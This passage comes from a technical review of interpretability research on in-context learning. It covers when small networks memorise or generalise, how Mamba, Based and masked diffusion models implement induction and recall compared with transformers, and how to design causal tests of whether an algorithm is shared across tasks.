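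In the simplified network, the number of chains at which memorising stopped being worthwhile rose roughly exponentially with the dimension of the task vector, up to about 100 dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues' theory of factual recall implies a similar relation between the dimension of a subject's vector and the number of subjects. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder reduced the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference. It therefore seems harder for a network to turn each task vector into the right table of probabilities than to tell many chains apart.

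### Loss against complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) propose that training balances how well an algorithm predicts the data against its complexity, an explanation that does not refer to circuits. A generalising predictor is a short program that works for any number of tasks. A memorising predictor predicts the training data better, but it must also store every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

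They tested this on tasks other than Markov chains:

- In the urn task, the network sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. The generalising predictor counts colours, while the memorising predictor works out which training urn the balls came from.
- In linear regression, the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a noisy linear rule. The generalising predictor estimates the rule with ridge regression, a standard statistical method, and the memorising predictor chooses among the rules used in training.
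- In classification, the network sees labelled items and has to label a final one. The generalising predictor copies the label of the most similar item in the prompt, and the memorising predictor recalls the label from training.

Their formula for the balance between the two predictors is

η(N, D) = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

N is the number of training steps and D is the number of training tasks. ΔL is the average loss of the generalising predictor on the training tasks minus that of the memorising predictor, so it measures what the network gains by memorising. ΔK(D)^β is their shorthand for the difference in complexity:

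ΔK(D)^β = log 2 · (K_M(D)^β − K_G(D)^β)

K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The network's output should then be a weighted average of the two predictions, with a weight for the memorising predictor of

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

The first term of η grows during training as evidence builds up in favour of the predictor with the lower loss. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that further training brings diminishing returns, so they give N an exponent below 1. The second term stays constant during training and comes from the assumption that networks are biased towards simple solutions.

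An example with invented numbers shows how the formula produces temporary generalisation. If γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.05 and the complexity term is 5, then η = 0.05√N − 5. The memorising predictor has a weight of 8% after 2,500 steps (η = −2.5), 50% after 10,000 steps and 92% after 22,500 steps. If more tasks doubled the complexity term to 10, the crossover would move from 10,000 to 40,000 steps, making the period of generalisation four times as long.

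### Measuring complexity and testing the formula

The ideal measure of a predictor's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that implements it, but no procedure can calculate this in general. To estimate it, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as Python code and removed the comments and unnecessary spaces. They then compressed the code together with any stored data, such as the table of training urns, using four standard compression programs, and took the smallest compressed size as the estimate.

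They calculated the losses and complexities independently of the trained networks. Only α, β and γ came from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions. They trained 11 networks for each of 72 combinations of task and settings. For each combination, they fitted the three numbers separately on 80% of the pairs of training time and number of tasks, and kept the other 20% for testing.

The formula closely matched the networks' output. Over all 72 combinations, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions. The average rank correlation for urns was 0.97, and the average agreement for classification was 0.92. Leaving out any of the three fitted numbers made the formula fit worse. By comparison, Park and colleagues' method, which describes a network as a mixture of algorithms, fits new weights for every combination of training time and number of tasks.

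Wurgaft and colleagues also report correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between the predicted weight of the memorising predictor and the measured position of the network's output between the two predictors. These correlations provide limited additional evidence, because a weighted average that matches the output well will nearly always have about the right weight. The tests on held-out conditions provide stronger evidence, although those conditions came from the same grid of training times and numbers of tasks.

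The formula makes predictions beyond the quality of fit. Setting η to zero gives the training time at which memorising overtakes generalising:

N*(D) = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

The crossover time should grow faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this prediction on urns. The test required 2 million training steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The crossover time did grow faster than the number of urns, but the last two observed times departed from the formula because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

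Other results show that program length is a limited measure of complexity. In three of the classification settings, the compressed code for the two predictors was about the same size, yet the networks clearly favoured memorising when there were few items. The researchers multiplied the size of the generalising code by five in these settings to get a good fit. Finding the most similar item in a prompt takes few lines of Python but may be harder for a transformer to learn. The formula also doesn't apply at the very start of training, when the network resembles neither predictor. In many runs, the networks memorised less completely than the formula predicts.

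Networks with wider feedforward layers memorised more, and the fitted value of β fell as width increased. A weaker penalty for complexity would explain this, but β was fitted separately for each width, so the result describes the effect of width without predicting it.

### Strategies that share parts

Algorithms may also depend on each other, although the explanation based on learning speed treats them as rivals. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They studied small transformers that first learned to label items from examples in the prompt and later lost this ability. In the hybrid strategy that replaced it, the network recalled the item's label from training but chose only among labels in the prompt.

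The hybrid strategy eventually displaced learning from the examples in the prompt, but the two shared parts of their circuits. In this setting, learning from the examples could not develop quickly on its own and depended on the slower growth of the hybrid strategy. Singh and colleagues call this mix of competition and cooperation "coopetition". They built a small mathematical model of it and used it to find a training set-up in which learning from the examples persisted.

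In the Markov task, forming an induction circuit might similarly make the later switch to memorising from pairs easier. Both circuits begin with attention to the previous state, so the network already has the first part of the memorising circuit. Gibson and colleagues did not test this. Their experiments on speed concern the lower threshold, where the alternative to the induction circuit is memorising from single-state counts, which does not need the previous state.

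### Where the explanations disagree

All these explanations allow a network to generalise first and memorise later, so observing that order does not favour any of them. Their predictions differ more clearly when researchers intervene in training.

If researchers slow the induction circuit without changing the data or the network's capacity, an explanation based on speed predicts that more networks will memorise. The loss and complexity of the ideal predictors stay the same, so Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts a shift only if α, β or γ changes. They allow these numbers to depend on how the network learns, so refitting them might account for the doubling of the lower threshold. But the formula alone would not have predicted the doubling, so this evidence favours the explanation based on speed.

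The formula gives all networks trained on identical data near a boundary the same intermediate weighting of memorising and generalising. Competition between circuits instead predicts that each network will settle on one or the other, as the 64 networks trained on 94 chains did. The comparison is not exact, because Wurgaft and colleagues did not study Markov chains and left out predictors based on different statistics.

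The explanations also make different predictions about very long training on many tasks. If capacity sets the upper threshold, a network trained on more tasks than that never memorises. According to the formula, any network will memorise eventually, as long as memorising still has a lower loss. In Gibson and colleagues' calculations, the ideal memorising predictor kept its advantage over a wide range of numbers of chains, so the formula would predict memorising across that range, but only after very long training.

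Wurgaft and colleagues have some evidence that networks that generalise would eventually memorise if trained for long enough. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, networks that still generalised well after 100,000 steps had moved closer to both predictors, and were approaching the memorising one faster. They use this to dispute an earlier claim that, above a certain number of tasks, networks only get closer to the generalising predictor. However, a network can approach a predictor without reaching it, and these numbers of tasks may be below the capacity limit. Testing larger networks would not settle the question, since both explanations predict that larger networks memorise more.

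If two strategies only compete, preventing one from developing should help the other. But if they cooperate by sharing parts, preventing one can delay the other or stop it from appearing, as Singh and colleagues found for learning from examples in the prompt.

Different explanations can hold for different cases. Speed explains the lower threshold in the Markov task better than the other explanations do, and limited capacity is a plausible but less certain explanation of the upper threshold. The balance of loss and complexity describes gradual changes over a wider range of tasks. It also applies to the urn task, where a one-layer transformer generalises temporarily without ever forming an induction head. Competition between induction and memorising circuits can't explain temporary generalisation in that model.

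### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in one network

A network can sometimes use more than one algorithm. Gibson and colleagues' networks trained on more than 256 chains predicted some of those chains better than pair counting could, but not others. A single network had therefore memorised part of its training set and handled the rest in a more general way. This evidence comes from the loss on each chain, which does not show which circuit handled which chain.

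Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, examined how both abilities can exist inside one network. They trained small transformers on dice with different biases, linear regression and Markov chains with six states. For a familiar task, they describe the residual-stream vector h at a middle layer as

h ≈ average vector + w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Kθ_K + vector for the current token

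Each θ is the task vector of one of the K training tasks. It equals the average residual-stream vector for that task after a long sequence, minus the average for all tasks. The weights w add up to 1 and approximate the probability that each task produced the sequence. In the two-chain example, they would be about 0.87 and 0.13 after A B A B A A B A. As the sequence gets longer, the weight of the correct task approaches 1.

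A mixture of this kind is too limited for many unfamiliar tasks. In the two-state example, each stored chain has the same probability of switching whether it is in A or B, so no mixture of them can represent a chain that nearly always switches from A but rarely from B. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that if the right predictions for new tasks can vary in many more independent ways than the task vectors do, an accurate network has to represent those tasks partly outside the space that the task vectors span.

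In their experiments, the networks often did so. For unfamiliar tasks, the networks stored information such as pair counts in directions almost at right angles to the task vectors, which kept interference low. These directions appeared only when the training set was diverse enough. The proof does not require the near-right angles, which were observed in the trained networks.

Coexistence therefore depends on task diversity, as the thresholds do, but it gives a different account of what the network does at any one time. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the weight of the memorising predictor depends on the number of tasks and the amount of training, and is the same for every prompt. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that the balance also depends on the prompt, with the network using task vectors for familiar tasks and other directions for unfamiliar ones. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted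 their formula only to familiar tasks, and they describe extending it to unfamiliar ones as important.

Yan and colleagues also looked for this structure in 12 pretrained language models and found that information about the task was concentrated in the middle layers. In a test on personas, the weights in one instruction-tuned model changed with the evidence in the prompt much as probabilities should. This is consistent with choosing among tasks learned in training, but the evidence is weaker than for the small networks, because researchers know exactly which dice or chains a small network trained on and usually cannot list the tasks a language model trained on. It is therefore hard to tell whether a language model's good answer to an unusual prompt comes from a general method or from a similar task in the training text.

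The description also has limits in small networks. Yan and colleagues hid a long string of balanced brackets among random symbols. Predicting the next bracket required tracking the whole bracket history, which a short summary of recent symbols can't capture, and the usual methods for finding task vectors failed.

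## Other architectures and training objectives

Nearly all the models discussed so far are transformers trained to predict the next token. If they share a mechanism, it could be because the task requires it, or only because transformers use attention and process text from left to right. To distinguish these explanations, researchers change the architecture or the training objective and check whether the mechanism changes too.

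State space models are a prominent alternative to transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for every earlier token and can look back at any of them. A state space model instead carries forward a state of fixed size and updates it at each token:

new state = share kept × old state + what the current token writes

Mamba, a state space model from 2023, uses the current input to compute both what share of its state to keep and what to write to it, so it can preserve information about some tokens and let the rest fade. Before updating the state, each layer also applies a short convolution that mixes the current token's vector with those of the three tokens before it.

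Early comparisons mostly measured how well the architectures performed. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) reports that Mamba matched transformers on simple mathematical functions and on language tasks. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024), state space models did poorly at retrieving items from the prompt, while transformers did poorly at sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few relevant inputs contain an odd or even number of ones.

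*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ten architectures could see strings from an invented language and continue in it. Transformers needed much less training data than the others. They had developed attention heads that work like induction heads but match several tokens instead of one, and their predictions resembled those made by counting what had followed the last few symbols. Recurrent and convolutional models improved when the researchers added such heads. The architectures differed much less on associative recall, a simpler test, though they may still solve it in different ways.

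### Associative recall

An associative recall prompt lists pairs of keys and values and then repeats one key. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the right answer is 3. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models with seven architectures on prompts of 32 pairs and used activation patching to find where each model connects a key to its value.

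They first corrupted the key, for example by changing the first C to another letter. The final C then matches nothing, so the probability of 3 drops. Next, they restored the original vector at a single position, at the input to the second layer. The position that brings the answer back indicates what the first layer has done:

- If restoring the vector at the value (3) works, the first layer has stored the key there, and a later layer can find the value by looking for C. This is induction.
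- If restoring the vector at the query (the final C) works, the first layer has already retrieved the answer.
- If restoring the vector at the key (the first C) works, the second layer does both jobs.

The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in per cent, for the widest models.

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
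|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute. Its convolution does what a previous-token attention head does in a transformer, so Based and the transformer carry out the same steps with different components. Mamba performs almost as well, but it has already moved the answer to the query by the end of its first layer. The other two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, give the right answer a probability below 10%.

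Arora and colleagues then tested the short convolution inside that layer. Mamba failed to learn the task without the convolution or when it covered only the current token, but succeeded when it covered two tokens. In models with the usual four-token window, the researchers corrupted the key again and restored only the convolution's output at one position. Among the ten models that had learned the task to some degree, the information about the key had moved to the next key in nine and to the value in one.

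In the example, the convolution at F covers "2 C 3 F", so Mamba can write C and 3 into its state together when it reaches F. When C appears again, the model reads out what it stored with C. Arora and colleagues count this as induction because it has the same two stages, connecting the key to the value and then looking the value up. A transformer, however, makes the connection at the value itself and looks the value up in another layer. Mamba must also have a way to make the connection other than writing at the next key, since a window of two tokens does not reach from F back to C.

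### Pairs at varying distances

In associative recall, a value always comes directly after its key, so a model can find pairs by position alone. Ordinary sentences are less regular. In "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", extra words could separate John from the chicken. Arora and colleagues created a second task, associative treecall, to capture this. They generated sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol has a parent symbol a variable distance away, and asked the model about one of these links.

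Most architectures used the same mechanism for pairs at varying distances as for adjacent pairs. Transformers and Based stored the association at the value, while Mamba retrieved the answer directly and performed at least as well as every other architecture.

Without convolutions, Mamba could not learn associative recall at all, but it reached 93.4% on treecall, slightly above Based (92.2%). In this version, restoring the vector at the value recovered most of the performance, so the model had learned the kind of two-layer induction found in transformers. Mamba can therefore learn induction without convolutions, but it did not do so when trained on associative recall.

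Arora and colleagues do not establish why. The treecall vocabulary had only 20 symbols, compared with 8,192 for associative recall, and the grammar made some links more likely than others. A model could therefore improve its guesses before it had a retrieval mechanism, and this early progress may have helped the mechanism form. Weak regularities in the data also affected whether an induction circuit developed in the Markov task.

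### Pretrained state space models

Models trained on ordinary text show signs of the same two stages. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. They found an induction circuit in Mamba similar in structure to the one in transformers, except that Mamba's short convolution often made it write a token's information into its state one position late. This delay resembles the behavior of the small models that stored a key at the next key.

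Wang, Ge and colleagues also compared what Pythia and Mamba represent. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's vector as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity over a million tokens matched it best. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

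The features that matched best between models tended to be simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a digit or a punctuation mark. Two models can both represent "this token is a comma" and still use that information differently. The induction circuit is therefore more direct evidence of a similar algorithm than the matching features, which are evidence of similar representations.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe another two-stage mechanism that both transformers and state space models learn. In a multiple-choice question, one set of heads summarises each option at a single token, and a later set uses the summaries to retrieve the option that the prompt calls for. The pattern is smoother in state space models than in transformers. As in associative recall, both kinds of model carry out the steps in the same order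 but use different parts to do so.

### Markov chains with one layer

Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) found in *From Markov to Laplace* that Mamba needs only one layer to predict a Markov chain from pair counts, whereas transformers needed two. They generated every training sequence from a new random chain with two states, so the models could not memorise a fixed set of chains. The ideal prediction is then the smoothed estimate from pair counts, where the amount added to each count depends on how the researchers generated the chains. A one-layer Mamba matched this estimate closely, a two-layer transformer matched it slightly less closely, and a one-layer transformer failed.

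The state update explains how one layer can be enough. In the notation of Bondaschi and colleagues,

H_t = a_t H_(t−1) + x_t b_tᵀ

Here H is the state, a_t is the share of the previous state that is kept, and x_t and b_t are vectors that the convolution computes from the last few tokens. If a_t stays close to 1, the state is a running sum of everything added so far. If the convolution also makes each term identify a pair of consecutive tokens, the sum records how often each pair has occurred. The model then only has to read out the counts for the current token.

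Under this account, the convolution must cover a context and the token that followed it. Mamba did need a window of at least k + 1 tokens when the next state depended on the last k states. A simplified version that kept the convolution but dropped other parts also matched the full model, while the full model failed without the convolution. Mamba produces the same output as a transformer's induction circuit, but a transformer attends to the earlier occurrences when it makes a prediction, whereas Mamba can update the counts as it processes each token.

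Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, show mathematically when attention or a state space model is more efficient. They study a version of linear regression in which the model must combine each response with the earlier input that produced it. If that input is always the same distance away, a state space model can do as well as attention with less memory, because its convolution fetches the input and its state stores the running estimate. If the model has to find the input by its content, a state space model with the usual gates needs exponentially more width than standard softmax attention to do equally well. These results concern what the architectures can represent, not what training will produce, but they fit Mamba's success with Markov chains and its difficulty with long lists.

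### Why Mamba misses items in long lists

The usual explanation for that difficulty is that a fixed-size state can't hold enough information. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested this explanation on two pretrained Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts named a person before giving a phonebook, so the model only had to store that person's number. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks, although the amount to store was the same.

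Mamba controls how much it stores with a gate, Δ, that it computes for each token. For a single number in the state, the update is roughly

new state = e^(−aΔ) × old state + Δ × b × input

where a is a positive constant and b also depends on the token. With a = 1, a gate of 0.01 preserves 99% of the old state and writes very little, while a gate of 3 preserves only 5% and writes much more. To retrieve a phone number, the model needs large gates at its digits and small ones at the entries that follow.

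Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the target number's digits, about ten tokens, from the run with the word "target" into the run without it. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked phonebook, and copying in the opposite direction removed the benefit. Multiplying the gates at the right digits by a constant brought accuracy close to 100%. The researchers had to know which digits mattered to do this, so the result shows that the gates can produce high accuracy, but not that the model can set them correctly.

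Without the marker, Mamba seems to identify the target entry too late. A linear probe could tell the target entry from the others after one or two layers with the marker, but only after nearly ten without it. The gates took several more layers to reflect the difference, and by then some of the layers where a larger gate would have helped had already passed. Given the same request and list, Mamba has to identify the right entry while reading it, whereas a transformer can wait until it has to answer, because its attention heads can still search the list then.

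### Function vectors without attention

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked for function vectors in transformers, state space models and hybrids of the two, all with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They selected heads using Todd and colleagues' method, treating the heads of a state space layer like attention heads, then added the selected heads' average outputs to prompts without examples.

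This improved the transformers and the original Mamba on recall tasks such as naming a country's capital, but had little effect on Mamba2, a later version. The two hybrids contain both attention and state space layers, which run side by side in Hymba and one after the other in Zamba2. In both hybrids, almost all of the improvement came from the attention heads.

Mamba2 can still learn from examples. When the researchers consistently swapped the labels in classification tasks, for instance calling hateful posts "non-hate", all the models picked up the new labels to some extent. Wang, Tse and Zhu speculate that Mamba2 learns in context through some mechanism other than function vectors. However, they only changed the heads' outputs at the last token, so Mamba2 might instead carry a description of the task in its recurrent state, where this intervention would not reach it.

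The type of task mattered as well as the architecture. Adding the vectors had less consistent effects when the model had to judge a passage in the prompt, such as the sentiment of a review, and it made Qwen2.5-1.5B perform worse. In most models, the heads that mattered most for these tasks were largely different from those for recall. The original Mamba was the exception, with more overlap, but it has only one head per layer, which left so few heads that the top 2% contained none. Two tasks are more likely to share a component when the components are large, as with whole feedforward blocks in Llama.

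### Filling in masked tokens

A model's training objective can change while its architecture stays almost the same. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and it generates text by doing this repeatedly. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained such models alongside ordinary autoregressive ones, which predict the next token. Both kinds had one to three attention layers of the same size and no feedforward layers, and both were trained on the same text.

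To measure induction, they repeated a sequence of 256 random tokens and compared the prediction of a token with the prediction in a sequence that did not repeat:

induction score = log P(right token, repeated) − log P(right token, not repeated)

Scores are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One-layer models scored near zero under both the autoregressive and diffusion objectives. Models with two or three layers suddenly learned induction after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps, and the diffusion models learned it earlier. A two-layer diffusion model scored 4.13 nats when copying from earlier text and 4.07 when copying from later text. A score of 4.13 means that the repetition made the right token about 62 times as probable, on a geometric average. An autoregressive model can't copy from later text because it predicts each token from earlier text only.

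The diffusion model's advantage came from seeing the text on both sides of the gap, not from being better at induction in general. With the neighbours on both sides visible, it scored 4.39, close to the sum of its scores for each side alone. When Catruna and Radoi hid the four tokens to the right of the gap, its score fell to 2.23, while the autoregressive model scored 3.46 using the text on the left.

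### Two routes to the hidden token

In the sequence "lime fox oak tin lime fox [mask] tin", the mask hides the second "oak". An ordinary induction head would start from the second "fox" and search for the first one. A diffusion model makes its prediction at the hidden position, and every hidden position starts with the same mask token, so the model must collect some information about the surrounding tokens before it can search.

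The two-layer diffusion models did this in two ways. In the first layer, one head recorded the token to the left of each position, and another recorded the token to the right. The hidden position and the first "oak" therefore both received the records "fox on the left" and "tin on the right". In the second layer, some induction heads matched the left-hand records and others matched the right-hand ones. Both kinds attended to the first "oak" and raised the score for "oak" at the hidden position.

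For the detailed analysis, Catruna and Radoi used slightly modified versions of the models whose parts were easier to separate. In the two-layer versions, removing the main head for either side lowered the induction score by 1.6 to 2.5 nats, from a baseline of 3.5 to 3.9. They also calculated that by far the largest part of the attention to the correct token came from matching a first-layer head's record at the hidden position with the same head's record at the source. In an ordinary induction head, only the source position needs such a record.

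Prompts with conflicting evidence tested whether the two routes work independently. For example, a model might have to fill the gap in "fox [hidden] tin" when the text also contains "fox oak elm", which matches on the left and supports "oak", and "ash jam tin", which matches on the right and supports "jam". The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, with a difference in log probability between −0.01 and 0.32. When both passages supported the same answer, the difference was 2.1 to 2.8, which makes that answer about 8 to 16 times as probable as the other. Removing the head that matches on the left moved the prediction towards "jam", and removing the head that matches on the right moved it towards "oak".

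The circuit also includes weaker heads that record the tokens two places away, and the score rose from 2.28 nats with one matching neighbour on each side to 4.29 with two. The diffusion models also computed what fraction of the whole text was masked, which affected how confident their predictions were. The autoregressive models have no masks to count, so this computation is new. It is largely separate from induction, which remained strong with 90% of the text masked as long as the nearest neighbours were visible.

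The diffusion models in this comparison had a different training objective from the autoregressive models, and they could also attend in both directions rather than only backwards. The route through the right-hand neighbour requires attention to later tokens, so the objective alone cannot account for it. Training a model to fill in masks while it can only attend backwards would help to separate the effects of the objective and the attention direction. The results also come from small models without feedforward layers, on random tokens.

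### Retraining a next-token model

A model that switches training objectives could keep its old circuits or build new ones. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared two existing diffusion models with the autoregressive models they were built from. Dream started from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA from Llama-2-7B.

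They used four tasks. Two depend mainly on earlier text: the "John and Mary" task, and completing an end year that must be later than the start year. The other two require the answer to fit the text as a whole. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling, it supplies a missing phrase between two passages. For each model and task, the researchers kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effect. They measured the overlap between the two models' sets in the same way as Rai and colleagues, and calculated the average layer of each set, weighted by the size of the effects:

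average layer = (sum of layer × effect) / (sum of effects)

| Task | Qwen and Dream: overlap | Average layer before → after | Llama and DiffuLLaMA: overlap | Average layer before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

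An overlap of 0.193 means that Qwen and Dream shared about 320 of their 1,000 selected connections on the "John and Mary" task, compared with about 16 on Countdown. Ablating the shared connections on the "John and Mary" task lowered accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of other selected connections left it at 92.4%. The shared connections therefore matter much more to the task than an equal number of the others, though they may have had the largest effects to begin with.

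Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining keeps old mechanisms where they still suit the task and reorganises the rest. The change in depth supports this better than the overlap does. In both pairs of models, the important connections moved to much earlier layers for Countdown and infilling, and moved less or not at all for the other two tasks. But the overlap between Qwen and Dream was higher for infilling than for the "John and Mary" task, whereas a simple split between reorganised and preserved mechanisms would predict the reverse.

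Low overlap is also hard to interpret because the circuit search can give different results on two halves of the same set of prompts, as Rai and colleagues found. Kong and colleagues included only prompts that both models answered correctly, which left about a fifth of the Countdown problems. They also point out that the retraining changed the data and how the model produces answers, as well as the objective. A useful control would be to continue training Qwen on the same new data with next-token prediction and measure how much its circuits change.

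### The same error bounds for both objectives

Theory gives a reason to expect both next-token and masked training to produce in-context learning, but it does not identify the mechanism. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, describe a predictor as a function f(ρ, x), where ρ summarises the examples in the prompt and x is the new input. The two objectives differ only in which examples ρ includes during training. For the fifth of ten examples, next-token training uses the four before it, while masked training uses the other nine.

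Under certain smoothness conditions, the upper bounds on the extra error shrink at the same rate for both objectives as the number of training tasks and examples grows. In experiments on learning mathematical functions, a masked model also performed about as well as a transformer similar to GPT-2. However, models with the same bound can still perform differently or use quite different algorithms. The theory also treats each input and its answer as a single unit and ignores the order of the examples, so it does not represent the heads that record a neighbouring token. The two kinds of model in Catruna and Radoi's experiment differed in those heads.

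### Which forms of sameness survive

The claim that models use the same components for a task does not extend to a new architecture. A pure state space model has no attention heads, and even when the Based model follows the same steps as a transformer, it uses a convolution where the transformer uses an attention head. The claim can apply when only the training objective changes and training starts from the old weights. In that case, it partly holds for the "John and Mary" task and barely holds for Countdown.

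Whether models use the same computation depends on their architectures and on how detailed the description is. Transformers and Based both store a key at the position of its value and look it up in a later layer. Mamba usually stores the key elsewhere and finishes within one layer, so its computation is the same only when described as broadly as "connect the pair, then look it up". Masked diffusion models also copy from a matching context, but they use a record of neighbouring tokens to find the match and can search from either side.

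The template also appears under other architectures and training objectives, at least for recall and copying. But this is the easiest kind of similarity to find, because the task itself imposes most of the template. Any system that answers 3 after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" has to connect C with 3 and use the second C to find that connection. A more informative result is that Mamba without convolutions learned two-layer induction on one retrieval task and failed on the other. Even with the architecture and objective fixed, the training data can determine whether a model acquires the mechanism at all.

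## Designing a test of whether an algorithm is general

Finding the same stages in two tasks is only weak evidence that they share an algorithm. A better test is to look for a result that would occur if the tasks shared an algorithm, but not if they only imposed the same template.

### Stating the claim and its rivals

The right experiment depends on the claim. To test whether two tasks use the same components, researchers can remove the components they found on one task and measure how much performance drops on the other. To test whether the tasks share a computation, they can move an internal state from one task to the other and check whether it has the predicted effect. They can test a claim about the template separately within each task.

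The next step is to write the rival algorithms as causal models. A causal model lists the intermediate values that an algorithm computes and what each one depends on, so it predicts what happens when an experimenter changes one of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, compare three algorithms for a task with four items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does:

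answer = [(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)]

Three algorithms always give the right answer, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. The first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The second stores only whether the first pair matches and does everything else in one step. The third stores a copy of the first item.

An intervention can distinguish the two algorithms. Suppose the input is A A B B, for which the answer is "yes", and the experimenter replaces the stored value with one from a run on C C D E. If the network stores whether the first pair matches, the answer stays "yes", because the first pair matches in both inputs. If it stores a copy of the first item, it now compares C with A, and the answer becomes "no". Taking the value from C D E E would not distinguish the algorithms, because both would predict "no". The prompts that separated the three binding mechanisms also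 work because the mechanisms predict different answers.

For a claim of generality, the rivals might be two ways of naming the next number or letter:

- Shared: find the item's place in its sequence, move one place, and name the item there.
- Separate: look up the next number in one stored list and the next letter in another.

Suppose an experimenter takes the difference between a model's activations on prompts that ask for the previous number and on prompts that ask for the next one, then adds it to the model's activations on a prompt that asks for the next letter. If the model uses a shared algorithm for numbers and letters, it should output the previous letter, but there is no reason to expect this if it uses a separate list for each.

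### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers must choose which layers to patch, how to measure the effect and what counts as success. With enough freedom in these choices, they can probably make two tasks appear to use the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines seven such choices and concludes that circuit-level evidence does not hold up when they are reasonably varied. A safer procedure is to make the choices on one set of prompts, then test them unchanged on a second set.

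The success threshold alone can change the result. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the "John and Mary" task. They copied the heads' outputs from a prompt with the other answer and counted how often the model then preferred that answer. Five versions of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seed all needed two heads to pass a 90% threshold. At 95%, some needed two and others needed three.

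A test also needs enough prompts, especially when the true success rate is close to the threshold. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, judging from 100 prompts led to a false claim of success 38% of the time, and judging from 2,000 prompts still did so 16% of the time. The number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so halving the distance takes about four times as many. Researchers can estimate this number with a pilot. He et al. registered 223 claims about seven instruction-tuned models, along with the number of interventions they expected to need. They confirmed 220, and 89% of these took a number of interventions within the predicted range.

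Showing that a circuit does not exist is much harder than showing that one does. A single working example proves that some pair of heads is sufficient, but ruling out every pair in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Similarly, finding one set of components that works on two tasks shows that the tasks can share those components, but an unsuccessful search rules out only the sets it tested.

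### Held-out tasks and controls

After fixing these choices, researchers apply the intervention to tasks they didn't use to make them. The model's answer might change for reasons unrelated to a shared algorithm, so each control should rule out one such reason. A random vector of the same length shows whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. A patch from the wrong task shows whether the effect depends on the task, and a patch from a different task with the same answer shows whether the vector only carries that answer.

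*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example in which the control changed the conclusion. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five attention heads damaged answers about clock times much more than answers to other questions. A linear probe could read information about the task from these heads. Restoring the most important head's normal output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Without the control, these results would suggest that this head signals whether to add or subtract.

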